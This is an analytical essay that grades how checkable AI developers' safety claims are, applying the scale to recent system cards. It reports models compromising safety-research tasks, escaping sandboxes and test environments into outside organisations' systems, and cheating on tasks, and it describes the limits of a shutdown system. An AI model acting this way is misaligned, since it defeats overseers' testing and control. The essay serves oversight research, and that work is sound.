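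| D | The developer ran it, and nobody outside has checked it | Enough method for a specialist to criticise: the kind and number of tasks, the elicitation, the scoring and the result |
| E | The developer ran it, and nobody outside has checked it | A conclusion and perhaps a score, but not the method or data |

An evaluation that meets the conditions for several grades gets the best of them. Most of the difficult cases involve evidence that only just meets or misses a condition.

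The usual obstacle to Grade A is a missing setting. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers public test results for 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, of which 96.5% lacked at least one setting that an outsider would need for a rerun, such as the limit on answer length. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both a developer and an outsider had reported results. The developers gave none of the basic settings, and the outsiders gave 16.6% of them. Requiring every setting would leave Grade A almost empty, so it is more useful to withhold an A only when a reasonable choice for the missing setting could change the conclusion. If a developer claims that its model refuses at least 80% of harmful requests, a missing setting probably doesn't matter when the reported rate is 95%, but it easily could when the rate is 81%.

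A system card may quote an outside tester that has published nothing itself. The developer chose what to quote, and readers can't see what was left out, so the evidence gets a B only if the tester has publicly confirmed the card's summary. Otherwise it gets a D or an E, depending on how much of the method the card describes.

Grade C requires an outside reviewer to work from the evaluation's records. If the reviewer only reads a draft of the system card and finds it reasonable, the evaluation stays at D, because only the writing has been checked. If the reviewer recomputes the scores from the model's saved answers, the scoring gets a C. The answers are a separate input and get their own grade.

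A developer can reach Grade D without releasing dangerous tasks, but it must describe them well enough for a critic to find a specific fault. If it reports only a score on "expert-written virology questions", the claim earns an E. If it also reports the number of questions, their format, and how it elicited and scored the answers, the claim earns a D. Outsiders complained that OpenAI's virology format was too easy for o3, which they could not have done without knowing the format.

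Sometimes a card gives no method but refers to a test in an earlier card. The claim gets a D if the developer states that it changed nothing, and an E if the developer doesn't say, because a change of software alone can reverse the ranking of two models.

A safety claim can also depend on inputs other than evaluations. For example, a claim that a model falls below a danger threshold depends on where the threshold lies. The threshold gets an A if the developer published it as a number or a clear rule before the test, and a C if an outside body confirms that it saw the threshold beforehand. It gets a D if the developer describes it only in words or publishes it after seeing the result, and an E if the developer keeps it private. Private thresholds are common. Vishwarupe and colleagues judge that developers who summarise attack tests related to dangerous weapons almost never publish the protocol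 or the reasons for the threshold. The final judgement that turns results into a verdict is also an input, and it gets a D if the developer explains its reasoning and an E if it does not.

### Grading a claim

1. State the claim in one sentence, including the model version, the ability or behaviour, and the people or setting it concerns.
2. List the inputs, which are all the results, thresholds and judgements that the conclusion depends on.
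3. Grade each input from A to E.
4. Find the significant inputs. Set each one in turn to its plausible worst value, leave the others as reported, and see whether the conclusion reverses.
5. Give the claim the grade of its least verifiable significant input.

The first step matters because one headline can contain several claims. Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of an invented paper whose title is the claim that a training method keeps a model below a danger threshold. They split that claim into a result on 2,400 private prompts, a result on a public benchmark, and a remark that 90 days of monitoring had shown no escalation. The evidence for each needs different treatment, and they would allow the third only as context. They also want authors to state which copy of the model they tested, in what environment, and with which safeguards or monitoring.

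Step 5 is the weakest-input rule. With the grades A to E written as the numbers 1 to 5, it is:

G = max { gᵢ : input i is significant }

G is the claim's grade and gᵢ is the grade of input i. The rule adapts the accounting principle, quoted in Deloitte's *10.5 Fair Value Hierarchy*, that a value takes the Level of its lowest-ranked significant input. The reversal test in step 4 is more definite than an accountant's judgement of significance, but the grader must still decide which worst value is plausible.

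Medical researchers use a similar test, called threshold analysis. *A threshold analysis assessed the credibility of conclusions from network meta-analysis* (Caldwell, Ades and colleagues, 2016) applied it to a review of weight-loss trials whose data favoured low-fat diets. For each of ten comparisons between diets, the paper calculated how large an error would change the recommendation. In six cases, an error of 5 kg in either direction made no difference. In three, an error of about 1 kg, the largest it treated as plausible, was enough to put low-carbohydrate diets first. Earlier reviewers' quality ratings of the comparisons did not predict which ones mattered. A grader of safety claims therefore needs to know both how checkable an input is and how much the conclusion depends on it.

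The weight-loss recommendation came from a formula, so the researchers could change a number and recalculate, but a developer's verdict often comes from people weighing several results. If the developer hasn't explained how the results lead to the verdict, the grader has nothing to recalculate and should treat the judgement as significant. Many claims about overall risk will get a D or an E for this reason alone.

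Choosing the plausible worst value is the most subjective part of the procedure. The margin of error around a developer's figure is too narrow to use here, because it accounts for chance but not for weak elicitation or badly chosen tasks. The grader should publish each worst value with the reason for choosing it, since disputes about a grade will probably be about one of these values.

Changing one input at a time can also miss inputs that matter only together. After step 5, the grader should therefore set all inputs graded worse than the claim to their worst values at once. If the conclusion reverses, the claim drops to the next grade down among those inputs, and the grader repeats the check with any inputs graded worse than that. If no single input was significant, this joint check starts from Grade A.

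### An invented example: help with a pathogen

In this invented example, a developer claims that version 2 of its model gives novices no substantial help with a pathogen. It has published a rule that the claim holds only if three test results all stay below their limits. All three tests used the released version.

The model answered 41% of the questions correctly on a public benchmark of laboratory knowledge, where the published limit is 60%. Outside biologists ran their own private test and published an average rating of 2.7 out of 4 for the model's advice, against a published limit of 3. The developer ran an internal trial in which novices planned work on a harmless organism. Those with the model got 6 percentage points more of the steps right than those with only a search engine. The developer described the trial in detail, but nobody outside has checked it. The developer says the result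 was below its threshold for "substantial" help but has not disclosed that threshold.

The grader must supply a range for the missing threshold. Suppose biosecurity specialists would defend any threshold from 10 to 20 points. The grader uses 15 as the working value and 10, the strictest, as the worst case. The grader then adds 5 points to the trial result for chance and 5 because the novices may have had too little practice with the model, which makes the worst case for the result 16 points.

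| Input | Grade | Reported value | Plausible worst value | Limit | Does the conclusion reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | A | 41% | 46% | 60% | No |
| Outside expert test | B | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3 | Yes |
| Internal trial | D | 6 points | 16 points | 15 points (assumed) | Yes |
| Threshold for the trial | E | Undisclosed (15 assumed) | 10 points | Must exceed the trial result of 6 | No |

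The expert test and the trial are significant, so G = max(2, 4) = 4, which is Grade D. A result of 6 points would pass even the strictest threshold the specialists would defend, so the secret threshold does not lower the grade to E. The joint check changes nothing, because the threshold is the only input graded below D.

With the other inputs unchanged, a different trial result can change the grade:

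| Trial result | Worst trial result against a threshold of 15 | Reported result against a threshold of 10 | Grade of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 12: holds | 2: holds | D, after the joint check |
| 6 points | 16: reverses | 6: holds | D |
| 12 points | 22: reverses | 12: reverses | E |

If the reported result is 2 points, neither the trial nor the threshold is significant alone, and the expert test would give the claim a B. But if the true result were 12 and the true threshold 10, the conclusion would reverse, so the joint check lowers the grade to D. If the reported result is 12 points, the undisclosed threshold determines the grade, because readers who accept every figure in the trial still can't tell whether 12 points counts as substantial help. The same is true of any reported result of 10 points or more.

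The developer could easily have avoided the E by publishing a threshold of 15 points before the trial. The threshold would then have been an A and the claim a D. If an outside body had also checked the trial's records, the claim would have been a C. For a B, an outside body would have had to run its own trial.

### Three notes beside the grade

A letter can't hold everything a reader needs, so every grade comes with three notes.

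One note records whether anyone outside has checked the claim, and what they found. This matters most for Grade A, which a claim can earn even if nobody has rerun the test. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark in their collection had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Different settings may explain many of these gaps, but a reader who assumed that a rerun would match the original would often have been wrong. The developer's own statement is not enough evidence for this note. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026), which rates AI systems that do research, similarly does not count a system's own report of having reproduced a result as independent reproduction.

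Another note covers the independence of any outside body, stating who chose it, who paid it, and who could block publication. Brundage and colleagues point out that when an assessment uses private information, the developer can strongly influence its timing, scope and publication. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and they want standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Even an unpaid tester may depend on the developer for access to the next model. The terms METR disclosed for its work on Mythos 5.2 would supply most of the information for this note.

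The remaining note gives the model version and the date of the test. Even if the model stays the same, a developer can connect a new tool or send some users to a different model. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They think findings should lapse when their assumptions stop holding. Grades should lapse in the same way. An A also lasts only as long as customers can use the version that the developer tested.

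The notes do not change the letter grade. If payment by the developer lowered a B to a C, a reader who saw a C could not tell whether the tester had been paid or had only checked someone else's work. For the pathogen claim, the full entry might read: "Grade D. Nobody outside has checked the trial. The developer chose and paid the outside biologists, who were free to publish. Version 2, tested in March 2026."

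### Testing whether two graders agree

A scale is of little use if the grade depends on who assigns it. To test this, two people grade the same claims without consulting each other and then compare their answers. In this invented result for 50 claims, the rows are the first grader's grades and the columns are the second's:

| | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
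| B | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 14 | 3 | 18 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Total | 4 | 7 | 6 | 18 | 15 | 50 |

The graders agree on the 39 claims along the diagonal, or 78%. Some of that agreement would occur by luck, because both of them use D and E often. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, allows for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

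Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.78, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Multiplying the two graders' totals for each grade, adding the products and dividing by 50² gives pₑ = (5×4 + 6×7 + 6×6 + 18×18 + 15×15) / 2,500, or 0.26. Kappa is therefore about 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. All 11 disagreements are between neighbouring grades, and weighted kappa, which penalises larger disagreements more, is 0.84.

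Kappa can be low despite high agreement when most claims fall into one grade. Suppose that each grader puts 44 of the 50 claims in E and six in D, and that they agree on 44 claims in all. Raw agreement rises to 88%, but kappa falls to 0.43, because two graders who almost always choose E would often agree by chance. In real data from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists who judged whether human reviewers' criticisms were correct agreed 84.7% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.12. An alternative measure by the statistician Kilem Gwet, which is less sensitive to this imbalance, was 0.81. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, suggest reporting two or more measures. Graders should also publish the whole table, which takes little space and lets readers calculate whichever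 measure they prefer.

Small samples are also a problem. *Dementia service readiness in Pakistan* had 36 ratings and left out kappa because its authors thought it was more likely to mislead than inform. A sample of 50 claims is only a little better.

It is uncertain how closely real graders would agree, but there is an encouraging precedent. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), volunteers scored how thoroughly developers and others had evaluated models' effects on society. Pairs of volunteers gave the same score in 85.4% of 390 cases and differed by at most one point in 96.2%.

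A less encouraging example comes from medicine, where reviewers rate evidence with a system called GRADE (unrelated to Grades A to E). Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012), in *From the Trenches*, had pairs of experienced reviewers apply GRADE to three large reviews. For the overall quality of the evidence, kappa was 0.44 in one review and 0.18 in another. It could not be calculated for the third, where the reviewers agreed 58% of the time. Some reviewers, but not others, gave "low" to any question with at least one study and kept "very low" for questions with none. Reviewers also struggled to judge precision without agreed thresholds for what would matter to patients.

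Graders of safety claims could easily have the same two problems, at the boundary between D and E and in choosing worst values. They should agree on how to grade some test cases before they start. If they later disagree, it helps to find out whether they listed different inputs, graded an input differently or chose different worst values, because each needs a different correction to the instructions.

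### Why B ranks above C

Developers often have more resources for testing than outsiders do. A developer's staff may have spent months on elicitation, while an outside body may get two weeks with the model. A careful check of the developer's evidence (C) can therefore reveal more about the model than a hurried outside test (B). Brundage and colleagues' Levels could also be read as ranking C above B, because an auditor can run its own tests at AAL-1 but reruns a sample of the company's tests only at AAL-2.

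The AAL order reflects how much access the auditor needs. An AAL-2 auditor also runs its own tests, so the Levels don't rank checking the company's tests above independent testing. Elsewhere in the paper, Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should be able to define their own measures and criteria, not just validate the company's.

B ranks above C mainly because an outside body that runs its own test depends less on the developer, though it still has to trust that it received the right model. Someone who checks a developer's records can find out whether the developer ran the test as described, but still relies on the developer's choice of tasks, prompts and scoring, much as Infinity Q's auditor relied on the founder's false contract terms. Readers who care more about thorough elicitation than about independence may reasonably prefer a good C to a weak B.

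### Why the weakest input and not an average

Averaging the grades would be more lenient, but it would produce false statements. The pathogen claim's four inputs have grades of 1, 2, 4 and 5, which average 3, or Grade C. That grade would mean that an outside body had checked the developer's evidence, which nobody has done. If the developer added four more public benchmarks, the average would improve to 2, or Grade B, even though the trial and the threshold would be no easier to check. Letter grades also have an order but no fixed distance between them, and Geijer and colleagues note that a mean is not meaningful for such data.

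The stricter rule has a precedent in medicine. Under GRADE, the overall rating is normally the lowest rating among the outcomes that are critical to the decision. CDC's *Chapter 10*, part of a handbook for US vaccine advisers, gives an example in which the evidence has high certainty for deaths, moderate certainty for hospital stays and side effects, and low certainty for quality of life. The overall rating is moderate because quality of life is treated as important but not critical.

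The weakest-input rule can seem harsh when one secret number lowers the grade of a claim that several good tests support. The reversal test removes much of this harshness, because a secret input doesn't lower the grade if the conclusion would hold even at that input's worst value. The grade still omits some detail, since two claims can both get an E when one has far more public evidence behind it. Graders should therefore publish the grades of the inputs too.

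### Why five grades and not three

Accounting uses three Levels, and Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three tiers for research papers: evidence that authors release publicly, evidence they show to a confidential panel, and evidence they can't share at all. Their scheme has an advantage over Grades A to E because evidence in its lowest tier can't support a statement that a model is below a threshold.

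The tiers describe what authors disclose, so there is no separate tier for a test that an outside body designed and ran. A three-grade version of the scale would have to merge B with C, which would hide who designed the test, and D with E, which would remove a developer's reward for publishing a method that critics can criticize.

Using five grades does reduce agreement somewhat. In the invented table, merging them into three would raise agreement from 78% to 94% and kappa from 0.70 to 0.88, mostly because six of the 11 disagreements are between D and E. Graders who can't reliably separate D from E can merge the two afterwards, but nobody can recover a distinction that was never recorded.

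Reuel and colleagues would object to letter grades altogether. They show readers separate signals, such as missing settings and who reported a result, and assign no grades or pass marks, because they want to make reporting choices visible without enforcing a standard. But the policy specialists they interviewed had little time and wanted clear takeaways, so the team also built a plain-language summary view. A letter with three notes serves the same readers, but it compresses more into one symbol than Reuel and colleagues think wise.

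## Grading the claims in recent system cards

Of ten recent claims about models from Anthropic and OpenAI, one gets a B on this scale, one a C, seven a D and one an E. Typically, the developer has described its evidence well enough for a specialist to criticise it, but nobody outside the company has checked it.

This sample is hand-picked, so it can't be used to rank companies, and it includes no claims from Google. It also favors claims that outsiders have written about, which tend to be better documented, so a random sample would probably contain more E grades. Another person grading these claims would surely change some of the grades.

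Two of the claims come from Anthropic's June card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. One of these claims is a finding that Anthropic reported from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Anthropic published two more claims in September, one in its card for Claude Opus 5.5 and one in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Another two concern Mythos 5.2. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed that model's November card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

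OpenAI made three of the claims. One, in *Control Room*, is about stopping its own models. Another is a test result on the launch page for GPT-6 Astra. The third is its July disclosure that some of its models had escaped a test environment, which METR (2026) investigated. The tenth claim, SecureBio's finding about GPT-6.2 Astra, is not strictly a developer's claim, but it shows what evidence for a B grade looks like.

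| Claim | Inputs | Weakest significant input | Grade | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June: the new Claude model's score on BenchCAD | Tasks; in-house implementation; grading | The implementation | D | Releasing the implementation, if the tasks are public (A) |
| June: Mythos 5 compromised safety-research tasks about seven times as often as older models | The UK institute's tests; the card's summary of them | The summary | D at best | The institute publishing or confirming the figure (B) |
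| July: OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems | Transcripts; METR's analysis | The transcripts, which OpenAI supplied | C | Hugging Face publishing matching records (B) |
| September: four Claude incidents, and no others as severe | Two-stage search of transcripts; judgement of severity | Claude's part in the search | D | An outside body searching a sample again (C) |
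| September: no sustained doubling of research speed due to AI, as of Opus 5.5 | Internal measures; share of the speed-up credited to AI | The internal measures | D | An outside check of the measures (C) |
| GPT-6 Astra launch: the model went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases | New in-house test; whether safeguards were on | The safeguards setting | E | Publishing the setting and the method (D) |
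| November: Mythos 5.2 does not cross the CB-2 threshold | Expert exercise; threshold in words; final judgement | The judgement | D | A rule fixed in advance, plus an outside check of the grading (C) |
| November: risk from misalignment of Mythos 5.2 is "low" | Eight supporting claims; behavioural tests; monitoring | The claim that threat modelling is sufficient | D | Little, while the last step is a judgement |
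| November: OpenAI can halt a job's output within 35 seconds | System design; timing; coverage | The timing | D | Surprise drills with an outside observer (C) |
| November: GPT-6.2 Astra, with production safeguards, refuses to help evade DNA-order screening | SecureBio's own requests | The same | B | Little, because publishing the requests would be dangerous |

### A benchmark score and the Simula analysis

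BenchCAD tests computer-aided design, so a score on it is a claim about ability, not safety. But Anthropic's reporting of its result shows how an internal testing setup can mislead readers even when the developer describes it. The system card described a change to the grading that Anthropic had not yet made when it ran the published tests. Anthropic corrected the card on 25 June, but for the 16 days before that, a specialist who criticised the grading it described would have been criticising a method those tests hadn't used.

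An earlier correction concerned Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending business. Anthropic had stated that Fable 5 did best at "max effort", but the correct setting was "high effort". Anyone who tried to reproduce the best score in the first two days would have used the wrong setting. Anthropic deserves credit for both corrections. A public rerun would probably have exposed either mistake, which is the practical advantage of a claim graded A over one graded D.

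The problem extends beyond these two tests. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the June card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its researchers assessed the reporting but did not test the models. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal testing frameworks or proprietary methods, while others need a very large computing budget or a configuration that the public interface doesn't offer.

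Anthropic could remove some of these obstacles by publishing its software, but the computing would still be expensive. A test that anyone may rerun but few can afford to is a borderline A. When Simula published its analysis, nobody outside Anthropic could rerun any of the tests, because a US export-control directive had led the company to shut both models down for every user. Any A grade would therefore have lapsed until the models were available again.

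Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. It judged that Anthropic disclosed more than either company about how its models compare with competitors' and about contamination of training data by test questions. Yet Anthropic's June card left out some details about contamination that its earlier cards had included.

Simula also objected to a background safeguard that reduced the model's performance on advanced tasks without telling users. This appears to be the safeguard against using Fable 5 to build rival AI systems, which Anthropic revised within two days of release. In Anthropic's own apps, the new version passes the request to an older model and notifies the user. Requests sent through the API don't switch automatically by default.

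Simula's most serious complaint is that Anthropic disclosed Mythos 5's safety regressions "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". Its researchers point out that the model had become worse at handling conversations about self-harm and at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. It had also become more likely to compromise safety research.

Simula's complaint is weakest on self-harm. Anthropic's executive summary plainly reports the regressions and says that new instructions to the model on claude.ai largely dealt with them, though those instructions would not protect people who use the model through another company's app. On prompt injection, the summary places Mythos 5 between two earlier models on coding and computer-use tests, so it did worse than one of them. The summary then highlights the best result so far on a benchmark by the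 security company Gray Swan. Both statements can be true, but a hurried reader will remember the record. Simula is right that the executive summary leaves out the safety-research finding altogether.

### The sevenfold finding

The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety-research tasks. Simula explains that compromising a task means actively working against attempts to test and evaluate the model's own behaviour. Anthropic's section on the institute's tests begins on page 129 of the June card.

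An outside body ran the test, which suggests a B, but the figure in the card is Anthropic's summary. Under the rule for quoted testers, it gets a D at best until the institute publishes or confirms it. This can seem perverse, because the rule guards against developers who quote selectively, and a developer that wanted to flatter its model would probably not have chosen this result.

Selection could still have affected this finding, since the institute may have had worse ones, or context that made this one less alarming. A developer's bad news about its own model is more believable than its good news, but no easier to check. The note beside the grade could record that the finding goes against the developer's interest.

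The ratio also means little without the underlying rates. An increase from 0.5% of tasks to 3.5% is sevenfold, and so is one from 10% to 70%. Someone deciding whether to let the model help with safety research would need the rates more than the ratio. Simula adds that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 shows comparable regressions, and it regards them as a pattern among frontier developers rather than a problem specific to Anthropic.

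### What the "low" rating depends on

Anthropic's rating of the risk from misalignment has changed over the year. In June the executive summary called the risk "low" while a later section called it "very low", and on 25 June Anthropic changed the summary to "very low". A careful reader could have noticed the discrepancy, but would have had to ask Anthropic which rating was right. Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in its August Risk Report and kept it there for Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2.

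The most concrete evidence published with the latest rating is a test in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5 in 39%.

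The fall from 39% easily justifies a headline like Kovacs's (2026) *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, but the comparison with Opus 5.5 does not. Anthropic would need about 60,000 independent scenarios per model to distinguish 3.1% from 3.3% with 95% confidence.

More surprisingly, the sandbox result seems to have little influence on the rating. Suppose that the true rate for Mythos 5.2 were 39%, as bad as that of Mythos 5. Anthropic's August Risk Report covered Mythos 5 and also put the risk at "low", so a model that misbehaved more than twelve times as often got the same rating. By the reversal test, the sandbox rate is not a significant input. (If Anthropic built the test after August, it did not know about the 39% when it chose the rating, and might have chosen differently.)

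The rating depends much more on the eight claims in that Risk Report. Two of them combine roughly like this:

chance of harm = chance of hidden misalignment × chance that the safeguards fail

Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, and considers harm from such misalignment "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Because these estimates are verbal, a grader has to supply the numbers. If the chance of such misalignment is 2% and the chance that mitigation fails is 40%, the chance of catastrophe is 0.8%. If they are 10% and 60%, it is 6%. Some people would not call even 0.8% low, and hardly anyone would call 6% low.

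Another of the eight claims is that Anthropic's threat modelling is sufficient, which nobody can test by running the model. In June Anthropic added two pathways by which a misaligned model could cause harm, one through other AI developers and one through major governments, because it said general release had created new routes to harm. Anthropic had good reason to add them, but the need for these additions suggests that the list may still be incomplete.

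Anthropic concedes in the Risk Report that its models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes and may recognise tests more often. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from what it had learned.

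Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the risk from Mythos 5.2 is low, although he calls such assessments "a function of vibes". He has reviewed many of these cards, so his agreement is some evidence for the claim. It doesn't change the grade, because he judged what Anthropic wrote without checking the records behind it.

A D seems right because Anthropic publishes its argument claim by claim, so critics can dispute a particular step. The best argument for an E is that the public version of the Risk Report is redacted. If one of the eight claims depends on redacted evidence, that evidence is graded E, and so is the argument as a whole. Readers can't tell whether any of the claims do, but a reviewer who had seen the full text could tell them without revealing anything secret.

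Outside checks could make the rating more credible, but they couldn't raise it above a D while the last step is Anthropic's own judgement. OpenAI has the same difficulty. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes safety cases, the structured arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, as "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI is hard.

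### Thresholds in words and in numbers

The biological claim about Mythos 5.2 shares a weakness with the one about Mythos 5.1, because nobody outside Anthropic knows what result would have reversed either. According to the passages of the card that Mowshowitz quotes, specialists used the model on difficult problems, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished within the 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic still found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment".

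By one measure, the model gave almost 80% more help than a model released seven weeks earlier, but the resulting plans were still poor. Anthropic gave more weight to the poor plans. Mowshowitz agrees with the conclusion but wants to know what higher number would have changed it.

The teams also had significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributes to particular products and tools, not necessarily to the model. A grader should allow for this when choosing a plausible worst value, because better software might raise the feasibility scores without any change to the model. Before the next exercise, Anthropic could commit to a rule, such as counting two reports that score 6 or more as crossing the threshold. Critics might find 6 too high, but they would have a specific rule to dispute.

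Anthropic's September claim about research speed is quantitative. The company wrote that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI. In November, according to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3. The claim holds if the factor is 1.9 but not if it is 3.

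METR's estimate suggests that Anthropic is close to the threshold, where the answer could depend on how "sustained" and "attributable" are interpreted. It doesn't refute the September claim, since research may have sped up in between. Mowshowitz cites the estimate in disputing Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's second autonomy threshold. The claim could get a C only if an outside body saw how Anthropic separates AI's contribution from that of extra staff and computing power.

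### Stopping a model within 35 seconds

OpenAI writes that its Control Room system "halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene". The system tracks research jobs, including training runs and evaluations. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, explains how it works:

1. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model in training, and can raise an alert or pause the job directly.
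2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends its identity number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks the model to generate anything, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it does not.

The delay comes from a cache, a temporary memory of recent permissions, which can keep approving a job for a short time after the stop order. If Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests by default.

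The 35-second figure is harder to grade than a test score because it is unclear what kind of number it is. OpenAI states it as a fact, 凤凰网 calls it the current maximum, and Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, calls it the objective. The explanation about the cache suggests that the limit follows from the design, because if permissions expire within 35 seconds, no job can run longer than that without a new permission. An engineer could check that reasoning, provided every request passes through the permission check.

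The claim is also narrower than it sounds. The full delay has three parts:

time to stop a model = time to notice the problem + time to decide + time to halt the output

OpenAI's 35-second claim covers only the last part. Olivier reports that an earlier alert failed to trigger the expected stop. After a failure like that, a model could keep running for hours and the 35-second claim would still be true. Stopping the model's output also might not stop a program the model had already started.

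Control Room's coverage is also limited. It covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is still extending it to other research. OpenAI's public products use a separate system with its own shutdown procedures. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, adds that the company's strongest models continually test its containment, but this is still an internal test, though it may be a tough one.

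The published design is detailed enough for a D. The claim cannot earn an A because only OpenAI has the machines. It could earn a C if an outside observer chose the moments for surprise drills, recorded how long each job kept running, and switched off Control Room itself during one drill. This would cost little compared with most outside testing and need not expose any trade secrets.

### Counting incidents

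In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described how Claude models had reached the open internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The company had looked for incidents with an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts. In August, before any outsider had read the transcripts, staff preparing them for METR to check found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

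Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding all four known incidents is only modest evidence that the search was thorough. A search that catches 70% of incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). Statistically, the result rules out only a search that misses more than about half of incidents. All four also happened in evaluations built by the same partner, so the search could be worse at finding other kinds of incidents. The count also leaves out an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of Mythos 5.

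OpenAI's July disclosure gets a better grade because METR examined the evidence. OpenAI had announced that several of its models exploited an unknown software flaw to break out of a test environment, then entered Hugging Face's systems. METR reconstructed the sequence of events from more than a thousand very long transcripts. METR acknowledges that the data did not capture a small fraction of the activity and that OpenAI redacted some figures to protect its intellectual property. METR also had to delegate much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents".

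These gaps hardly weaken the basic claim that the models got out and got in. They matter more for a claim that the models did nothing else, which could turn out to be false if the missing fraction contained something serious.

### An outside measurement of cheating

In December, Gray Swan began publishing its own measurements in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026). Across 25 scenarios, it counted how often AI agents cheated on their tasks:

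| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates are Grade B evidence, or Grade A if outsiders can rerun the scenarios. The note on independence should mention that Anthropic has used another Gray Swan benchmark in its system cards, and should state whether any developer paid.

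With only 25 scenarios, small gaps in the table mean little. If every scenario had the same number of runs, each would account for 4% of the total. Fable 5.2 could have reached about 4% by cheating in every run of one scenario and no others, or by cheating occasionally in many. The gap between it and GPT-6.2 Astra is smaller than the 4 percentage points one scenario could contribute. A single unusual scenario could not explain the gap between the first three models and the last two.

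OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases gets an E because the launch page leaves it unclear whether the safeguards were on, and turning them off might produce a different number. The strength of the claim also depends on the number of attempts. The true rate could still be as high as about 6% after 50 attempts with no failures, but is probably below 0.3% after 1,000. The claim matters more for Astra than for most models because in August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the model might reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack. Gray Swan's 0.8% result for GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, makes a low rate more believable than OpenAI's own number does, although Gray Swan tested for a different fault.

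Claude's rates are harder to reconcile. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the two are the same underlying model, so Gray Swan's 4.1% and Anthropic's 3.1% for leaving the sandbox apply to closely related systems. But for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that its monitoring caught unwanted actions, aimed at finishing the user's task, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. The first two rates come from scenarios designed to tempt the model to misbehave, while the third comes from monitored use, most of which probably doesn't do this. A buyer who wants to know how often the model will misbehave at work would also need to know what share of ordinary tasks resemble the tests.

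## How outsiders can be enabled to check a claim

Seven of the ten claims graded above got a D, in most cases because nobody outside the company had checked the evidence. Developers can let outsiders check it in several ways, from publishing a whole test to proving mathematically that a particular model produced a particular score. The grade a claim can then get depends mainly on who designed the test and who can run it.

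| Route | Best grade | Main cost | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing everything needed for a rerun | A | Computing, and the test's future usefulness | Later models may train on the tasks |
| Private test set held by an outside body | B | Writing and guarding the questions | The public can't judge the questions |
| Access for outside evaluators | B | Staff time and security | The developer sets the time and terms |
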